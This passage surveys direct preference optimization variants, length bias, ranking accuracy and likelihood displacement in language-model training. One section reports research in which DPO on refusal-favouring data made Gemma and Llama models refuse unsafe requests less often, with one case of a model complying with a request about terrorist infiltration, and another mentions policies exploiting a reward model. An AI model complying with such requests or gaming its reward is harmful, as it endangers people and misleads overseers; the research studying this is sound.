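A raw sum of log-probabilities penalises long answers, as it did in the early summarization tests. If the log-probability averages −1.5 per token, 20 extra tokens lower the sum by 30.

Training on raw sums tends to produce long answers, even though raw sums favor short ones. Meng and colleagues explain that when the chosen response is the longer one, the policy can rank it first only by inflating the probabilities of long sequences. When they tested this by removing the length correction from their own method, the resulting model wrote long, repetitive text. It also ranked pairs wrongly when the chosen response was shorter than the rejected one, so training had overcorrected for length. CPO's answers were on average 50% longer than those of their full method.

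DPO avoids the built-in penalty because the policy and the reference model both assign a negative log-probability to each token, and these largely cancel in the log-ratio. But the log-ratio is still a sum over tokens. If training makes every token of some style of answer 2% more probable, a 100-token answer has a log-ratio of about 2 and becomes about 7 times more probable, while a 300-token answer has a log-ratio of about 6 and becomes about 400 times more probable. This is probably one reason DPO can make answers longer even when the labels only slightly favour length.

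Park, Rafailov and colleagues (2024), in *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, measured the effect on a 2.8-billion-parameter model. Chosen responses averaged 79.6 tokens and rejected ones 75.7 in a dialogue dataset, compared with 37.9 and 35.2 in the Reddit summarization data. After DPO, the model's answers were about twice as long as the responses in the data. Smaller values of beta gave longer answers, and in the dialogue task most of the growth came within the first tenth of a pass through the data.

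They then checked whether the implicit reward favours length. It had little or no correlation with length on responses from the dataset, but length explained 30–46% of its variance on answers that the trained policy generated. So the bias appeared mainly on answers unlike any in the training pairs.

Their remedy is to subtract $\alpha$ times the number of tokens from the reward in the KL-penalised objective. Repeating the DPO derivation with this penalty gives

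$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{R-DPO}} = -\log \sigma\big(\hat r_\theta(x,y_c) - \hat r_\theta(x,y_r) + \alpha N_c - \alpha N_r\big)$$

where $N_c$ and $N_r$ are the two lengths in tokens. The plus sign before $\alpha N_c$ may look wrong for a penalty on length. It works because the length difference now accounts for part of the label, leaving less for the log-ratios to explain. For the pair in the table, an $\alpha$ of 0.01 adds 0.2 to the margin of 0.5 and lowers the pair's weight from 0.38 to 0.33. If the chosen response were the shorter one, the weight would rise instead.

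At a given beta, the penalty shortened answers without significantly changing how often GPT-4 preferred them to the dataset's chosen responses. The benefit is clearer at equal length. Penalised models with a small beta wrote answers as short as those of unpenalised models with a beta of 0.5, and their win rates were higher by close to 20% on dialogue and 15% on summarization. GPT-4 tends to favour long answers, so its judgments probably don't overstate the gain.

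Meng and colleagues later tested the penalty on larger models with AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark in which GPT-4 Turbo compares a model's answers with its own. On the length-controlled win rate, which corrects for the judge's bias toward long answers, the penalty raised DPO's score from 15.1% to 17.4% for a Mistral base model but lowered it from 18.2% to 17.6% for a Llama 3 base model. The penalty therefore seems useful where length is a visible problem, but not as a general improvement.

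### SimPO and ORPO: averaging over tokens

Simple Preference Optimization (SimPO), the method of Meng and colleagues, replaces the sum with an average and has no reference model:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SimPO}} = -\log \sigma\left(\frac{\beta}{N_c} \log \pi_\theta(y_c \mid x) - \frac{\beta}{N_r} \log \pi_\theta(y_r \mid x) - \gamma\right)$$

The target margin $\gamma$ is how far the chosen response's score must exceed the rejected response's before the preference probability in the loss rises above one half. Averages differ much less than sums do, so beta has to be larger than in DPO. Meng and colleagues recommend a beta of 2.0 to 2.5 and a $\gamma$ of 0.5 to 1.5. For the pair in the table, a beta of 2 turns the difference of 0.3 into a margin of 0.6. Subtracting a $\gamma$ of 0.5 leaves 0.1, which gives a loss of 0.64.

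Averaging matters more than the target margin. With the Mistral base model, SimPO had a length-controlled win rate of 21.5%. The rate fell to 16.8% without the target margin and to 11.9% without averaging, which is below DPO's 15.1%. Raising the target margin $\gamma$ kept improving reward accuracy on unseen pairs, but beyond some point the generated answers got worse.

Meng and colleagues also argue that the average suits the way models generate text, since generation involves no reference model. This holds for search procedures that rank candidate answers by their average log-probability. It seems weaker for ordinary sampling, which produces each response with its full probability, the exponential of the sum. The case for averaging therefore rests mainly on the experiments. (Their saving of about 10% in memory also depends on the DPO implementation, because one can compute the reference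 model's log-probabilities separately from the training step.)

Odds Ratio Preference Optimization (ORPO) also averages over tokens, but it compares odds. Write $p(y)$ for the exponential of the average log-probability per token, which is 1 divided by the perplexity. The loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{ORPO}} = -\log p(y_c) - \lambda \log \sigma\left(\log \frac{p(y_c)}{1-p(y_c)} - \log \frac{p(y_r)}{1-p(y_r)}\right)$$

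*ORPO* (2024) merges supervised fine-tuning and preference training into one stage. It argues that odds are safer there, because a loss on probability ratios would suppress the rejected response too strongly in a model not yet adapted to the task. When $p$ is 0.9 for one response and 0.8 for the other, the log-probabilities differ by only 0.12 but the log-odds differ by 0.81, so a modest difference in probability already removes much of the odds-based loss. *RainbowPO* (2024) notes that ORPO resembles CPO, which also combines a supervised term with a comparison that needs no reference model.

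ORPO's single stage turns out to be a disadvantage. Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2025), in *The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur*, trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model in one stage and in two, using the same data. One-stage ORPO reached a length-controlled win rate of 14.8%. Supervised fine-tuning followed by training on the odds term alone reached 24.1%, about level with DPO's 23.4%. Multiplying the log-odds by a beta, as DPO does with its log-ratios, improved the result further.

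### Reference-free training and maximum entropy

SimPO began as a practical design, without a derivation like DPO's. Çağatan and Akgün (2025), in *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF*, supply one by replacing the KL penalty with a bonus for entropy, the average of $-\log \pi(y \mid x)$ over the policy's responses. Entropy is high when the policy spreads its probability over many responses. The objective becomes

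$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] + \beta\, \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\big[-\log \pi(y \mid x)\big]$$

and its optimal policy is proportional to $e^{r/\beta}$, with no reference model in the formula. Solving for the reward gives $\beta \log \pi^*(y \mid x)$ plus a constant for each prompt, which cancels within a pair as it does in DPO.

This leaves the difference in raw log-probabilities. Çağatan and Akgün say that the averaging and the target margin were added later and don't follow from the derivation. So the theory fits CPO's preference term better than SimPO's. It also gives no reason to prefer the averaged score, even though averaging made the largest difference in the experiments.

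They then tested the entropy bonus in online training, where the policy generates new summaries and a reward model scores them. They used models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters and averaged the bonus over length so that longer summaries wouldn't receive a larger bonus. At a learning rate of $10^{-6}$, all three models exploited the reward model, whatever the size of the bonus. At $10^{-7}$, the smallest model trained stably and improved, but it did as well without the bonus. The 2.8-billion-parameter model never beat its starting point, even at $5 \times 10^{-8}$. With a KL penalty, it trained stably at a learning rate 20 times higher.

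As the policy drifts from the reference model, the KL penalty grows and pulls it back. The entropy bonus grows as the policy's own responses become less probable, so it can reward further drift. When Çağatan and Akgün reversed the bonus's sign, the smallest model no longer failed at the higher learning rate, but the 2.8-billion-parameter model still did.

SimPO may avoid this problem because it trains on a fixed set of responses. Çağatan and Akgün also found that during DPO training, the reference model's difference between chosen and rejected log-probabilities, averaged over each batch, stayed in a narrow range. A constant such as $\gamma$ might therefore replace much of what the reference model contributes. This explanation is plausible, but the experiments cover one summarization task with a single run per setting. They are a good reason for caution about removing the reference model in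 online training, but weaker evidence about SimPO as people normally use it.

### Does any variant reliably beat DPO?

Papers that introduce a new method usually report experiments in which it beats DPO. The table compares such results with those of two later studies. Arena-Hard is a benchmark of 500 difficult prompts on which a language model judges the responses, and GSM8K is a set of school mathematics problems. The GSM8K tests, from *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?* (Li, 2026), used Qwen 2.5 models with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters.

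| Method | Arena-Hard, Llama 3 8B (Meng and colleagues) | Arena-Hard, Llama 3.1 8B (Gorbatovski and colleagues) | GSM8K, 1.5B (Li) | GSM8K, 7B (Li) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 15.9% | 19.0% | 49.8% | 83.9% |
| IPO | 17.8% | 19.1% | 52.4% | 81.4% |
| SimPO | 23.4% | 21.5% | 38.2% | 85.8% |
| ORPO | 10.8% | 20.9% | 53.9% | – |
| CPO | 5.8% | – | 51.4% | – |

The two Arena-Hard columns are for similar models trained on the same datasets. SimPO leads DPO by 7.5 points in the first column and by 2.5 in the second, where the confidence intervals overlap. ORPO's score nearly doubles from the first column to the second. Gorbatovski and colleagues searched the same range of learning rates for every method, tuned beta for each and gave ORPO a separate supervised stage. Much of the difference between the original methods therefore seems to come from tuning and training set-up.

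Whether a loss compares the two responses mattered more in their experiments. DPO, IPO, SimPO and ORPO train on the difference between the two responses' scores. Other losses push the chosen response's score up and the rejected one's down separately, however large the gap already is. On the 8-billion-parameter model, all four methods that use differences outperformed all four that don't. The choice between log-ratios and odds had no consistent effect.

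Li compared DPO with 19 variants at 1.5 billion parameters, with five runs each. After correction for multiple comparisons, none was significantly better than DPO and only SimPO was significantly worse. The variants may still differ, since ORPO's average was 4 points above DPO's and five runs are few. SimPO's result may partly reflect Li's settings, a beta of 0.1 and a $\gamma$ of 0.5. At these settings, the chosen response must lead the rejected one by 5 in average log-probability per token to reach the target, compared with 0.25 at a beta of 2 with the same $\gamma$.

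But SimPO came first at 7 billion parameters with the same settings, so beta can't be the whole explanation. Li attributes the reversal partly to formatting, since SimPO's model was better at putting its answers in the form the test requires. A software bug also made repeated runs identical, so SimPO's 2-point lead over DPO is effectively based on one run.

Other comparisons don't produce a consistent winner either. In tests on four models, *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (Liu et al., 2025) found that ORPO did best on some instruction-following and mathematics benchmarks with base models, while IPO and CPO did well on difficult reasoning with instruction-tuned models. *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter* (2026) reports that CPO and KTO, a method that learns from single responses labelled good or bad, did no better than DPO on chat benchmarks and sometimes did worse. *Gradient-Aligned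 Pair Selection for Personalized Preference Optimization* (2026) found no consistent gain from IPO, CPO, KTO or ORPO when training models to write product reviews.

So no variant reliably beats a well-tuned DPO. SimPO is the variant most worth trying on chat models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, if one tunes its beta and target margin. These results fit Lambert's view that the choice of algorithm matters far less than the starting model and the data.

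## What training does to the probabilities of the two answers

When the DPO loss falls, the implicit reward fits the preference labels better, but the policy may still rank the rejected response above the chosen one, and the chosen response may not have become more likely. This is because the loss depends only on how much the gap between the two log-probabilities has changed, not on the gap's initial size or which log-probability changed.

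### Ranking accuracy and reward accuracy

Researchers count correct pairs in two ways. Ranking accuracy is the share of pairs in which the policy gives the chosen response the higher probability. Reward accuracy is the share in which the chosen response has the higher reward, which under DPO means that its log-probability has risen more, or fallen less, than the rejected response's. Chen, Malladi and colleagues, in *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings*, consider ranking accuracy more important in practice because a model generates text by sampling from its own probabilities, not from their ratio to a reference model's.

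They prove how low the loss on a pair has to be before the ranking is right. Let $c$ be the amount by which the reference model favours the rejected response in log-probability, and $d$ the amount by which the policy favours the chosen one. The DPO loss on the pair is then

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\big(\beta (d + c)\big)$$

The ranking is right when $d$ is zero or more. The loss falls as $d$ grows, and at $d = 0$ it equals $-\log\sigma(\beta c)$. So the policy ranks the pair correctly exactly when

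$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} \le -\log \sigma(\beta c)$$

With beta at 0.1, the threshold works out as follows. The last column gives the pair's weight in the gradient at the threshold.

| Reference model's lead for the rejected response ($c$) | Loss at which the order flips | Weight of the pair at that loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.693 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.598 | 0.45 |
| 10 | 0.313 | 0.27 |
| 50 | 0.0067 | 0.0067 |

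When the reference model only slightly favors the rejected response, training can easily reverse the order. A lead of 50 in log-probability is almost impossible to reverse, because the pair nearly stops affecting training long before its order flips. Such leads are not unusual, since at an average log-probability of −1.5 per token, a rejected response 33 tokens shorter than the chosen one leads by about 50 from length alone. If the reference model already orders a pair correctly, the order stays correct as long as the pair's loss doesn't rise above its starting value. The average loss over a dataset can therefore fall a long way while hardly any rankings change.

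In 2024, Chen and colleagues measured open models with up to 7 billion parameters on six preference datasets and found that most of the preference-tuned models had a ranking accuracy below 60%. For two of those models, DPO barely changed the accuracy. On the test pairs of HH-RLHF, a dialogue dataset from Anthropic, Tülu 2 ranked 46.7% of pairs correctly before DPO and 46.1% after it, and Zephyr went from 46.2% to 46.5%. These figures use summed log-probabilities, which put chosen responses at a disadvantage because they tend to be longer, but averaging over tokens only brought the two tuned models to about 51%. On one synthetic dataset, many models had averaged scores above 90%, probably because the pairs were easy, since even GPT-2, which had no preference training, reached 81.5%.

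They also trained three models with DPO on HH-RLHF and tracked 1,000 of the training pairs. In the run with the 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model, DPO had corrected fewer than 10% of the pairs that the reference model ranked incorrectly by the checkpoint with the lowest validation loss, where a developer would normally stop. Most of the fall in the loss came from wider margins on pairs that were already ranked correctly. Ranking accuracy improved substantially only long after the model had begun to overfit.

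One might suspect that the KL penalty simply forbids larger corrections. To check this, Chen and colleagues calculated what perfect training would achieve. If a share $q$ of labellers prefers the chosen response, the optimal policy satisfies

$$\frac{\pi^*(y_c \mid x)}{\pi^*(y_r \mid x)} = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_c \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_r \mid x)} \left(\frac{q}{1-q}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

With 80% agreement and beta at 0.1, the last factor is $4^{10}$, about a million, which is enough to reverse a log-probability lead of 13.9. On a dataset with several human votes per pair, the optimal policies would have ranked a median of 93–99% of pairs correctly over a range of betas. The actual models ranked 40–42% correctly. This comparison probably overstates the failure. Unanimous votes would imply an infinite ratio, so the calculation replaces them with near-certain ones, but these still require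 a larger shift than any sensible training run would produce.

Ranking accuracy doesn't measure the quality of what users read, because a model may write good answers even if it misranks two answers that someone else wrote. Chen and colleagues agree, and they tested how ranking accuracy relates to the win rate, the share of prompts on which a judge prefers the model's answer to another model's. They used the Pythia model's answers to 500 prompts, with GPT-4 as the judge. Early in DPO training, while the weights were still close to the reference model's, the two measures rose together. Later, ranking accuracy kept rising while the win rate fell, even though the loss on test data was still falling. Ranking accuracy therefore seems informative about generated text only near the reference model, and a developer who trained until the rankings were right would probably end up with a worse model.

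The theorem suggests that DPO gives its largest gradient weights to pairs whose ranking it is unlikely to correct. *FocalPO* (2025) instead focuses training on pairs that the model already ranks correctly.

### How the chosen answer can become less likely

A model can rank two responses correctly without the chosen one having gained probability. For example, training on the pair from the earlier DPO example, with the same reference model and beta at 0.1, could end with different probabilities for the two responses.

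| | Chosen response | Rejected response |
|---|---|---|
| Log-probability under the reference model | −50 | −48 |
| Log-probability under the trained policy | −55 | −65 |
| Log of the ratio | −5 | −17 |

The margin is $0.1 \times (-5 + 17) = 1.2$, so the loss has fallen from 0.69 to 0.26. The pair now counts as correct under both ranking accuracy and reward accuracy. But the chosen response is about 150 times less probable than before.

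Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, named this likelihood displacement. By their definition, it has occurred if training lowers the loss and the average log-probability of the chosen responses is also lower afterwards. *On the Sparsity of Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) gives a clear trace of it, from a run of GPT-2 Medium on 100 pairs from HH-RLHF:

| Epoch (pass through the data) | Chosen log-probability | Rejected log-probability | Gap |
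|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −247.2 | −258.9 | 11.7 |
| 100 | −280.5 | −334.5 | 54.0 |
| 1,000 | −308.3 | −436.9 | 128.6 |

The fall also occurs outside thousand-epoch runs, which are far longer than anyone would use in practice. *ACPO* (2026) reports it in models that handle both images and text, where the chosen response's implicit reward rose briefly under DPO and then declined.

The DPO loss allows this outcome because lowering the rejected response's probability is enough to bring the loss towards zero. Cho, Oh and colleagues (2025) point out in *Rethinking DPO* that as this probability approaches zero, the margin grows without limit, however the chosen response's probability changes, as long as it stays above zero. The derivative of the loss with respect to the rejected response's probability also contains the factor $1/\pi_\theta(y_r \mid x)$, which becomes very large as that probability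 shrinks.

That explains why the loss allows the chosen response's log-probability to fall, but not why it falls. The gradient contains a term that raises it. If the model had a separate adjustable score for every complete response, a DPO step on a single pair would always make the chosen response more probable. This displacement must therefore come from the parameters that responses share.

### Shared parameters as the cause

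Gopalan and colleagues construct a small example. A policy has three possible responses, A, B and C, with true rewards of 1, 2 and 0. Its only parameter is $\theta$, and the three probabilities are proportional to $e^{\theta}$, $e^{-\theta}$ and 1, so raising A's probability always lowers B's. The data contain 50 comparisons of A with C, but only 5 of A with B and 5 of B with C. DPO fits the many comparisons of A with C, which A tends to win, and ends with probabilities of 0.47 for A, 0.21 for B and 0.32 for C. B, the best response, now has the lowest probability. With 10 comparisons of each pair, DPO gives B a probability of 0.48, the highest of the three.

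A language model scores every possible next token using the same hidden vector, a list of numbers that summarises the preceding text. Each token in the vocabulary also has its own output vector, and its score is the inner product of the two vectors (multiply the entries pairwise and add up the results). The softmax function then turns the scores into probabilities. When both responses are a single token, a DPO step moves the hidden vector in the direction of the chosen token's output vector minus the rejected token's. This raises scores most for tokens whose output vectors align with that difference, which may not include the chosen token.

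Here is an invented example with three tokens and vectors of two numbers. The chosen token is "No", the rejected one is "Never", and the difference between their output vectors is (1, 1). For simplicity, the output vectors stay fixed, and the hidden vector takes one step of size 1 along this difference.

| Token | Output vector | Change in score | Probability before | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
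| No (chosen) | (−2, 1) | −1 | 0.85 | 0.13 |
| Never (rejected) | (−3, 0) | −3 | 0.05 | 0.001 |
| Yes | (2, 1) | +3 | 0.10 | 0.86 |

The first number roughly measures agreement. "Never" is more strongly negative than "No", so moving from "Never" towards "No" also means moving towards "Yes". The step raises the probability of "No" relative to "Never" from 17 times to about 126 times, as the loss is designed to do. But the most probable answer is now "Yes", the opposite of the chosen answer.

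Razin and colleagues observed this in real models. Their prompts each contained a statement, and the model had to answer in one token whether it agreed. They fine-tuned three models on the chosen tokens and then ran DPO on one prompt at a time. The table gives the largest drop in the chosen token's probability during training, averaged over ten prompts.

| Model | Chosen over rejected | Probability of the chosen token |
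|---|---|---|
| OLMo 1B | Yes over No | 0.96 → 0.27 |
| OLMo 1B | No over Never | 0.85 → 0.01 |
| Gemma 2B | Yes over No | 0.99 → 0.77 |
| Gemma 2B | No over Never | 0.65 → 0.44 |
| Llama 3 8B | Yes over No | 0.99 → 0.03 |
| Llama 3 8B | Sure over Yes | 0.98 → 0.39 |

The falls in probability range from 0.21 to 0.96. When the two tokens had similar meanings, much of the probability often went to tokens with the opposite meaning. Training OLMo to prefer "No" to "Never" made "Yes" more likely, and training Llama to prefer "Sure" to "Yes" made "No" and "Never" more likely. Earlier papers attributed displacement to limited model capacity, many training examples or the supervised stage before DPO. These experiments show that none of these is necessary for displacement, because it occurs with a single prompt and also without the supervised stage. It also occurs with IPO's loss.

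For longer responses, the hidden vectors at every position matter as well. Razin and colleagues derive a score for how strongly a pair should cause displacement, which they call the centred hidden embedding similarity (CHES). Let $H_c$ be the sum of the hidden vectors over all positions of the chosen response, and $H_r$ the same for the rejected one. Then

$$\text{CHES} = \langle H_c, H_r \rangle - \lVert H_c \rVert^2$$

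where the angle brackets denote an inner product. The score is high when the model represents the two responses similarly. To test it, they sorted UltraFeedback pairs by score and trained separately on groups of 512 from different parts of the ranking. The higher the group's score, the further its chosen responses fell, and in the groups with low scores they became more probable. The number of edits needed to turn one response into the other, which an earlier paper had proposed as the cause, did not predict the fall. This matters for pairs of safe and vulnerable code, which may share most of their tokens. The overlap alone doesn't settle whether the safe version will lose probability, and one has to measure it.

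Kim, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, got a different result for single pairs. One gradient step on one pair made the chosen response more probable and the rejected one less probable. Many chosen responses became less probable only when they trained on a whole dataset. They attribute this to updates for one pair affecting similar responses in other pairs. The two findings are compatible if the outcome depends on how similar the responses in a pair are, as the CHES experiments suggest. Other pairs in the dataset can then further reduce the chosen response's probability.

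### The squeezing effect

Another mechanism explains why the fall tends to grow as training continues. When gradient descent lowers the probability of one token, the most likely of the remaining tokens gains the most. Suppose four candidates for the next token have probabilities of 0.70, 0.20, 0.09 and 0.01, and training pushes down the last one. The scores of the other three rise in proportion to their probabilities. After a step of size 1, the probabilities are 0.80, 0.14, 0.06 and 0.002. The rejected token has lost less than 0.01, while the most likely token has gained 0.10, nearly all of it from the two middle tokens, which were not rejected.

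When DPO lowers the probability of a rejected response, that probability moves to whichever token is most probable at each position, and the resulting sequence need not be fluent or even grammatical. *The Alignment Tax Is Graded* (2026) credits Ren and Sutherland with discovering this squeezing effect in DPO. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) uses it to explain why both responses in a pair lose probability after prolonged training. The effect is stronger when the rejected response is already improbable, so it gets worse as DPO suppresses that response.

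In *Gradient-Gated DPO*, Mouiche and Bahi (2026) measured the effect in a 410-million-parameter Pythia model trained on HH-RLHF. The log-probability of chosen responses fell by 11.9 and that of rejected ones by 26.35, while the log-probability of the model's most likely tokens rose by 5.85. The log-probability of responses unrelated to either response in the pair fell by 27.55, more than that of the rejected ones.

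There is also a statistical reason to expect some decline. Developers often fine-tune the reference model on the chosen responses first, which makes these responses resemble its own samples. Averaged over samples from the reference model, the log-ratio is

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_{\text{ref}}}\left[\log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right] = -\text{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}} \,\|\, \pi_\theta)$$

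which is never positive. If the policy changes at all, responses typical of the reference model must on average become less probable. *MaPPO* (2025) attributes this argument to a 2024 paper by Rafailov and others, and describes its conclusion as being that DPO inevitably lowers the likelihood of chosen responses. "Inevitably" seems too strong. The chosen responses are a finite, selected set and not an average over everything the reference model might write, and several training methods do raise their log-probability.

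### When displacement is harmless

Since the probabilities of all responses add up to 1, other responses gain what the chosen and rejected ones lose. Razin and colleagues call displacement benign if the responses that gain are as good as the chosen one, and catastrophic if they are much worse.

The largest fall in their one-token experiments, when the probability of Llama's "Yes" went from 0.99 to 0.03, was benign because the probability moved to variants such as "yes" in lower case or with a space in front. A fall in the probability of one exact response matters even less when responses are long. A log-probability of −50 corresponds to a probability of about $2 \times 10^{-22}$, so nobody would have seen that exact response anyway. The quality of what users see depends on the many similar responses around it. Razin and colleagues suggest that displacement is often benign in general instruction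 following, because DPO improves models on such tasks. A shift is less likely to be harmless when few answers are acceptable, as with a mathematics problem or a request that the model should refuse.

Researchers tested how DPO affects refusals, using Gemma 2B and Llama 3 8B models already trained to follow instructions and refuse many unsafe requests. Each model generated two responses to each unsafe prompt in the SORRY-Bench benchmark. A judge model marked refusals as preferable, and a reward model broke ties. The researchers then used DPO to train each model on its own pairs, with refusal as the only goal. On the training prompts, Gemma's refusal rate fell from 80.5% to 54.8% and Llama's from 74.4% to 33.4%, with similar falls on test prompts. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) describes one case in which Gemma refused to explain how a terrorist organisation could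 infiltrate a government agency before training, but complied afterwards.

For more than 70% of the prompts, both responses were refusals. DPO was therefore lowering the probability of one refusal to favour another, much as with "No" and "Never". Having the model generate its own pairs helps with coverage but didn't prevent this, because a model that usually refuses will usually produce two refusals. The experiment shows that a model can become less safe even when every label in the data favours safety, but it used small models and only unsafe prompts, so it doesn't show how often this happens in ordinary training.

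### Remedies

One remedy is to change the data. When Razin and colleagues kept only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-corrected CHES scores, DPO raised the refusal rates instead of lowering them. Keeping up to 15% also worked, but when they kept more, DPO lowered the rates again. This strongly supports their account of the cause, though having to discard at least 85% of a dataset would be a major drawback. Training on human-labelled responses from a variety of other models also avoided displacement.

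Adding a supervised term to the loss, as SLiC-HF and CPO do, is simpler. In the refusal experiment, this term prevented the fall in refusal rates but raised them less than filtering did. *The Alignment Tax Is Graded* used such a term throughout and reports little decline in the probability of chosen responses, but it had no run without the term for comparison.

The term's weight, $\alpha$, is hard to choose. Cho and colleagues note that DPO's own push on the chosen response has a coefficient of at most $\beta$. With $\beta$ at 0.1 and $\alpha$ at 1, a common setting, the supervised term is at least ten times as strong, and its share grows as the DPO weights shrink. When they trained a Qwen model with 0.5 billion parameters for 100 epochs on a small sample of UltraFeedback, these settings pushed the chosen responses' probability towards 1 and moved the model far from the reference.

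DPO-Positive (DPOP) subtracts a penalty, $\lambda \max(0, -\hat r_\theta(x, y_c))$, from the margin only when the chosen response falls below its reference probability. For the pair at −55 and −65, the chosen response's reward is −0.5, so a $\lambda$ of 5 lowers the margin from 1.2 to −1.3. The policy can still make up for the penalty by lowering the rejected response's probability further, which Cho and colleagues regard as a basic flaw. But in their Qwen run, DPOP raised the probabilities of the chosen responses and kept the policy close to the reference model, so the flaw may not matter much in practice. *Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization* (2026) reports that DPOP and the supervised term both reduced reward accuracy more than the other methods it compared.

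Bounded-DPO, the method that Cho and colleagues propose, limits how much the rejected response can contribute. In the loss, it replaces the policy's probability of the rejected response with a mixture:

$$\lambda\, \pi_\theta(y_r \mid x) + (1-\lambda)\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y_r \mid x)$$

With $\lambda$ at 0.5, the mixture can't fall below half the reference probability, so suppressing the rejected response adds at most $\beta \ln 2$ to the margin, or 0.07 at a beta of 0.1. Increasing the margin further requires raising the probability of the chosen response. The pair at −55 and −65 would have a loss of 0.93 instead of 0.26, which is worse than at the start of training. For a single pair whose loss never rises, the chosen response provably keeps at least a share $1-\lambda$ of its reference probability.

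On IFEval, a test of following precise instructions, Bounded-DPO scored 27.2 against DPO's 25.3 with a 0.5-billion-parameter model, and 74.3 against 72.7 with a 7-billion-parameter model. On GSM8K, the smaller model solved 30.0% of problems with Bounded-DPO, 27.5% with DPO, and 26.9% with DPO plus the supervised term. Each result comes from one run, so the differences are suggestive at best. The GSM8K score for DPO with the supervised term gives some reason to doubt that raising the probability of the chosen responses is enough to improve a model.

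Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *DPO-Shift*, multiply the rejected response's log-ratio by a factor $f$ slightly below 1:

$$-\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_c \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_c \mid x)} - f \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_r \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_r \mid x)}\right)$$

They prove that, compared with a DPO step, one step of this method changes the chosen log-probability by an amount proportional to $1-f$ times the inner product of the two responses' gradients. When the inner product is positive, as it was for 71.4% of UltraFeedback test pairs, lowering one response's log-probability also lowers the other's. Pushing the rejected response down less therefore usually leaves the chosen one more probable than DPO would, but it also reduces the reward margin. When $f$ was set to 1.05, which strengthens the push, a Llama 3 8B model soon produced unreadable text.

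At $f = 0.95$, the same model's perplexity on unseen chosen responses was 4.5, compared with 19.0 after DPO. This confirms that the method keeps those responses more probable, but it isn't independent evidence that the model writes better. On MT-Bench, where GPT-4o gives answers to 80 questions a score out of 10, the $f = 0.95$ setting scored 6.44, slightly below DPO's 6.51. The best of the 16 settings scored 6.74, but with that many settings and so few questions, its lead of about 0.2 over DPO could easily be chance.

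Mouiche and Bahi compared several remedies on the 410-million-parameter Pythia model. Their method, Gate-DPO, also multiplies the rejected log-ratio by a factor below 1, but computes that factor separately for each pair. The factor stays near 1 while the rejected response's tokens are reasonably probable and shrinks once they become improbable, which is when squeezing does the most damage. They also tested Cal-DPO, which adds a term that pulls the implicit rewards towards fixed targets. The figures are changes in log-probability since the start of preference training.

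| Method | Gap between chosen and rejected | Chosen responses | Unrelated responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | +14.5 | −11.9 | −27.6 |
| DPO after longer supervised training | +8.9 | −12.2 | −20.3 |
| DPO-Shift | +14.8 | −10.6 | −25.1 |
| IPO | +8.5 | −1.0 | −7.8 |
| Cal-DPO | +7.8 | +1.0 | −3.0 |
| Gate-DPO | +8.5 | +1.2 | −1.4 |

DPO-Shift barely helped here, unlike on larger models, so its benefit may depend on the model or on how $f$ is set. IPO's fixed target prevented most of the fall, although it was not designed to. IPO, Cal-DPO and Gate-DPO, which prevented most or all of the fall in the chosen responses' log-probability, ended with a much smaller gap than DPO. A developer who compared runs by that gap alone would pick DPO-Shift or DPO, even though both lowered the log-probability of the chosen responses by more than 10.

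The most theoretical remedy replaces the KL penalty. Pipano, Sabach and colleagues (2026), in *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences*, consider penalties of the form

$$\sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, f(t_y), \qquad t_y = \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

where $f$ is now a function. The KL divergence is the case $f(t) = t \log t$. For suitable functions, the DPO derivation still works and the implicit reward becomes $\beta f'(t)$, where $f'$ is the derivative of $f$. They then show that the resulting loss is also the exact solution to a different problem, in which the penalty covers only the responses in the dataset. In that problem, if some response outside the dataset has at least as high a reward, the optimal policy lowers every response in the dataset to at most $t_{\min}$ times its reference probability, where $t_{\min}$ is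 the point at which $f$ is smallest. For the KL divergence, $t_{\min}$ is $1/e$, or 0.37. A function whose minimum lies at 1 or above avoids this forced decline.

SquaredPO uses $f(t) = (\log t)^2/2$, which has its minimum at 1, where $t$ is the ratio of a response's probability under the trained model to its probability under the reference model. Its implicit reward is $(\beta/t)\log t$, so it works like DPO with a beta that grows as a response becomes less probable. Suppose the chosen response's log-probability stays at its reference value and the rejected one's falls by 2. With beta at 0.1, the margin is 0.2 under DPO and 1.5 under SquaredPO. A modest fall in the rejected response's log-probability therefore removes most of the loss, which leaves little to gain from pushing it down further and lowering the chosen response's probability as well.

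Pipano and colleagues trained Llama 3 8B on Reddit summaries for four epochs. Under DPO, 99.63% of the chosen responses that became less probable in the first epoch kept losing probability in every later epoch, compared with 4.21% under SquaredPO. For a 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on UltraFeedback, the figures were 35.57% under DPO and 1.64% under SquaredPO. Chosen responses still lost some probability under SquaredPO. The condition on the minimum of $f$ is necessary for preventing displacement, but Pipano and colleagues haven't proved that it is sufficient.

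The Llama model's win rates against its own starting point, with GPT-4 as the judge, show how far this protection translates into better summaries.

| Epochs | DPO | SquaredPO |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51.8% | 50.8% |
| 2 | 45.0% | 50.6% |
| 4 | 34.7% | 51.0% |

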